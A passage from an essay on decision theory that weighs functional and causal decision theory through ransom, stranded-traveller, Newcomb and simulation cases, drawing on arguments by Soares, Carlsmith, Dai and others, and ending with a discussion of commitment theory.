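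One reply to Dai was that the man might be a deluded version of himself who has miscalculated a digit that is actually odd. With these amounts of money, he has a reason to pay on this account only if he thinks the chance that he is deluded is more than about 1%. He can make that chance much smaller by checking the digit again.

### A situation that refusal would make impossible

Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, prefers an account that needs only one reality. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, his comments on Carlsmith's essay, he imagines offering someone a cookie or a bonk on the head and telling her that she will choose the bonk. The cookie sounds better, but taking it would make that statement false. She can't choose sensibly until someone tells her what happens in that case.

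Soares thinks a traveller who has reached the city is in the same position. She is there because an accurate driver foresaw that she would pay. If she weren't going to pay, he would have foreseen that instead and left her in the desert. So when she imagines keeping the money, she should imagine dying in the desert, even though she remembers being driven to the city.

He therefore denies that she passes up a guaranteed payoff, contrary to what MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs implies, because he thinks keeping the money in the city was never one of her options. He adds that nobody will ever find a traveller whom the driver judged accurately and who then kept the money. This is true, but only because anyone who keeps it shows that the driver misjudged her.

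Real drivers and kidnappers make mistakes, so Soares divides the problem into cases. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the kidnapper reasoned correctly about the captive and a 5% chance that he made an error that left him, in effect, tossing a coin. He is then right 97.5% of the time. All the main theories agree that the captive should keep the money if he made the error, so Soares thinks the real disagreement is about what she should do if he didn't. Soares says he has sketched a proof that anyone who disagrees with FDT must also disagree with it about perfect predictors, though he hasn't checked the proof carefully.

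Carlsmith replies that someone could accept the division and still keep the money. The captive can see that she is at home. If she doesn't pay, the kidnapper must have made an error, and in that case she was right not to pay. Soares answers that she is treating the kidnapper's accuracy as something she controls.

But a causal theorist can make the same complaint about Soares, who treats the agent's location as something she controls. If the kidnapper judged her correctly, she can't both be at home and keep the money. When a causal theorist imagines her keeping it, he supposes that the kidnapper was wrong, whereas Soares supposes that she isn't at home. Carlsmith's two AI systems don't have to make this choice, because neither has seen anything that its decision could contradict.

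Soares also says that people who reason in the way Carlsmith describes are easy to blackmail and would sometimes pay to avoid learning things. These are good reasons not to be such a person, but they don't settle what to hold fixed when the agent imagines refusing. If Soares is wrong about what to hold fixed, she pays 1,000 to escape a danger that is already over. Soares accepts that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a fair objection to his view.

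### The computation that the kidnapper consulted

In the remaining account, the captive thinks of herself as an algorithm. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who thinks FDT comes from a way of looking at the world in which "I am an algorithm" replaces "I am a physical object". If the captive is an algorithm that the kidnapper ran when he judged her, then she was there when he decided to release her.

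Soares makes a more modest claim. He distinguishes a whole person from the simple procedure that makes her decisions. In his example, Omicron, Omega's little sister, can't predict what a man will draw but can easily predict whether he will take one box. She has run his decision procedure without running the whole man. Soares thinks that his own decision procedure can influence whatever comes after each place where it runs, including places in the past, though he doesn't think that he personally can control the past.

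Carlsmith says that if a squid-like creature light-years away shared his decision procedure, he would feel that he was controlling something else far away. Soares would say that one procedure controls both Carlsmith and the creature. They soon agree that much of their disagreement is about how to use the word "you".

The captive still has to decide whether the procedure's success gives her a reason to pay. It does if she identifies with the procedure and cares how well it does everywhere it runs, because saving her life in the cell was worth far more than 1,000. But if she thinks of herself as a woman at home who happens to have this procedure, its past success gives her no reason to pay now.

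Soares also says that someone who is still unsure about Newcomb's problem uses much more of her whole self to decide than someone who has settled on a theory. This matters for a captive who had never thought about ransoms before. Suppose she first reads about FDT a week after her release, and it persuades her. A kidnapper with a perfect simulation of her would have foreseen this, but one with only her diary would not have, so his decision may have depended very little on what she is now deciding.

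When the ransom is small, FDT may require paying even if refusing would have lowered the chance of release only slightly, as it did for the captive whose kidnapper judged her mostly by her accent. But suppose he wanted 300,000 and would free her 60% of the time if she would end up paying. Under FDT, she should then pay only if refusing would have lowered that chance by more than 18 percentage points. She may therefore be right, under FDT, to keep a large ransom because the kidnapper couldn't have foreseen her reasoning.

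The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose 2026 critique of FDT started a long online argument, doubts that any fact settles how far one algorithm depends on another. FDT's defenders can't measure dependence by correlation alone, because FDT would then give the advice they criticise EDT for giving. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a program checks people for a lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Deciding not to smoke would then be evidence that the program hadn't damaged your health. If such evidence were enough to show dependence, FDT would tell people not to smoke, even though smoking does them no harm.

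One reply to Bentham's Bulldog describes a case where a player can work out the connection without using correlations. A player in a red room faces her twin in a blue room. The twin runs the same program, except that it uses a language in which capital and small letters have swapped roles. She reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that her program cooperates in the red room.
2. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, she gets another valid computation, so her program would also cooperate in the blue room.
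3. Translating the program into her twin's language doesn't change what it does, so her twin cooperates too.

The same argument shows that if she defects, so does he. This is a good answer for exact copies of known programs, but it doesn't help much with a kidnapper, because nobody knows how to translate his impression of a diary into the captive's reasoning.

### Could she be the prediction?

A person who rejects all three accounts might still pay because she isn't sure she is the real captive. Suppose the kidnapper predicts her choice by running a detailed simulation of her, in which she believes she has reached home. The simulated woman can't tell that she is simulated, because otherwise her choice would be a poor guide to the real woman's. So when the captive decides whether to pay, she may be the simulation, and the real woman may still be in the cell.

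This would give even a CDT agent a reason to pay. Let s be the probability that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares about what happens to the real woman. If she is simulated, paying gets the real woman released, which is worth 1,000,000, less the 1,000 that the real woman will then pay. If she is real, paying just costs her 1,000. She should pay if

s × 999,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which means that s must be above 0.1%. Carlsmith reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a defence of this sort for taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

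Carlsmith doesn't think the possibility of being a simulation rescues CDT, because the argument depends on what the simulated person wants. She may care only about herself, and the kidnapper may switch her off as soon as she has chosen. In that case CDT gives her no reason to pay, since paying does nothing for her if she is simulated and costs her 1,000 if she is real. Carlsmith adds that the two AI systems in his thought experiment should cooperate even if each knows which one it is, say, because one wears a blue hat and the other a red one.

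Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about selfishness, and also says that he knows he isn't a simulation because he is conscious and the simulation, we can suppose, isn't. A commenter replied that if he can tell the difference, the simulation will be a bad predictor of what he does. But an unconscious program could go through the same steps, wrongly conclude that it was conscious, and refuse to pay. The prediction would then be accurate, and a captive who reasoned like this would never get home. Her own conclusion would still be true, though, so a causal theorist who is sure that she is conscious can consistently keep the money.

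The same commenter thought that this kind of selfishness is a problem for every decision theory. An example from the discussion shows the problem for CDT. Someone is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish person wants the chooser to give away the two scoops, but after it the chooser wants the one scoop for himself. The commenter's answer is to care about the person outside the simulation as well. A captive who cares about that person has a reason to pay if she might be simulated, but only because of what she values.

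The simulation argument also fails when the kidnapper is a poor predictor. Suppose he looks at her face, guesses, and is right 60% of the time. Under FDT she should still pay, since she loses 400,600 on average by paying and 600,000 by refusing. But nothing in his head resembles a woman at home deciding whether to send money, so a CDT agent can be practically certain that she isn't a simulation in his head, and she has no reason to pay.

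A defender of FDT could say that the threatener's guess contains the agent's decision procedure, even if it doesn't contain her. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* replies that she can see and feel things, unlike the procedure in his head. To get FDT's answer, she would have to act as if she didn't know whether her own experiences were happening. One commenter answered that she can be certain of her experiences and still choose by a method that ignores them. This is consistent, but it describes what an updateless agent does without giving a reason to be one.

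### Can FDT do without metaphysics?

According to *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their conclusion that FDT works without metaphysics. The essay accepts that this may be true of the formal theory, but holds that an agent who has already received a blackmail letter needs one of the three accounts to see why she should refuse to pay.

Dai points out that he was open about this from the start. His first post on updateless decision theory described an agent as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. It proposed that a general decision theory should by default consider all such structures, because they might all physically exist, or because people might care about them even if they don't exist. The FDT paper played this down, but Dai says he doesn't remember noticing that when its authors asked him to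 review a draft.

Several commenters thought the essay confused a way of calculating with a claim about what exists. People can say a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads without believing in one world where it lands heads and another where it lands tails. Similarly, a CDT agent in a deterministic universe considers acts it was never going to perform. In the commenters' view, an FDT agent can have ordinary beliefs about reality and judge an act good because it belongs to the best strategy.

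This seems right as a defence of FDT's consistency. But the newly created AI can still ask why it should care about the best strategy when refusing will make things worse for it. Replying that good acts are, by definition, parts of good strategies won't persuade an agent that judges acts by their effects.

One commenter compared the blackmail victim to someone playing a single hand of poker who rolls a die to decide whether to fold. If the roll comes up "fold", game theorists would tell her to fold, even if raising would win more, and nobody would think this involved strange metaphysics. The comparison fails because, in equilibrium, a player randomises only between moves with the same expected value. Following the roll and folding therefore costs her nothing on average, while refusing to pay costs the blackmail victim 999,000.

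Judging acts by the best strategy also requires a point of view from which that strategy is best. Carlsmith asks how far back an agent should go. As a child he might have followed a religion he now rejects, and he wouldn't want to be bound by what he would have committed to then. There may also never have been a time when the agent knew what kind of choice she would face but not how it would turn out. If the stranded traveller chooses her policy from an early enough point of view, the best one might be never to get into the driver's car, to discourage her younger self from going into the desert. Meacham's theory has the same problem, and the captive can't solve it by pointing to the moment she chose a plan, because she never made one.

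Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about whether to call paying "rational", since everybody agrees that it is good to be someone who pays. He suggests keeping gratitude and promises out of the traveller's case by replacing the driver with an unconscious machine, which demands that she burn the money and destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine. Even if everyone agreed on what to call her decision, she would still have to decide whether to burn the money.

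### Loyalty to a past self

For readers who don't accept any of these accounts, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* recommends a more ordinary idea, commitment theory. A person resolves once and for all to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She keeps to this out of something like loyalty to the person who made the resolution. She doesn't have to believe that she can change the past, or even that her later acts are rational. In MacAskill's Bomb case, she would keep her resolution and burn to death, thinking she had been very unlucky.

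The theory works best for a captive who made such a resolution before the kidnapper judged her. The resolution helped cause her release, and her loyalty to it explains why she pays. But this doesn't show that she has a reason to pay in the original case. If she values loyalty, the 1,000 already includes that value. If her resolution forces her to pay, she no longer has a decision to make, as Schwarz says of people who have bound themselves.

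One reply to Bentham's Bulldog raises a related problem for comparisons between FDT and CDT. Defenders of FDT often assume that a person can decide to follow their theory before anyone predicts what she will do. That decision would itself bind her, and a CDT agent would gladly make it because it would cause others to trust her. If the captive can decide in her cell to follow FDT, it is unfair to assume that a CDT agent in the same cell cannot bind herself. If neither can bind herself, the one who gets home does so because of the disposition she already had.

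Soares thinks that honour often leads people to the right answer in these cases. In his view, someone who pays because he is "a man of my word" is approximating the correct reasoning. But the woman with the diary never gave the kidnapper her word, and she has no earlier resolution to be loyal to.

She could make a commitment now. If she resolves to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, including paying the ransom she is now considering, she loses 1,000. If she applies the same resolution only to people who judge her from tomorrow onwards, she gets the same future benefits and keeps the money. The blackmailer's victim would save 999,000 by excluding the letter he has already received. Commitment theory therefore gives both of them a good reason to bind themselves for the future, but an even better reason to exclude the cases they already face.
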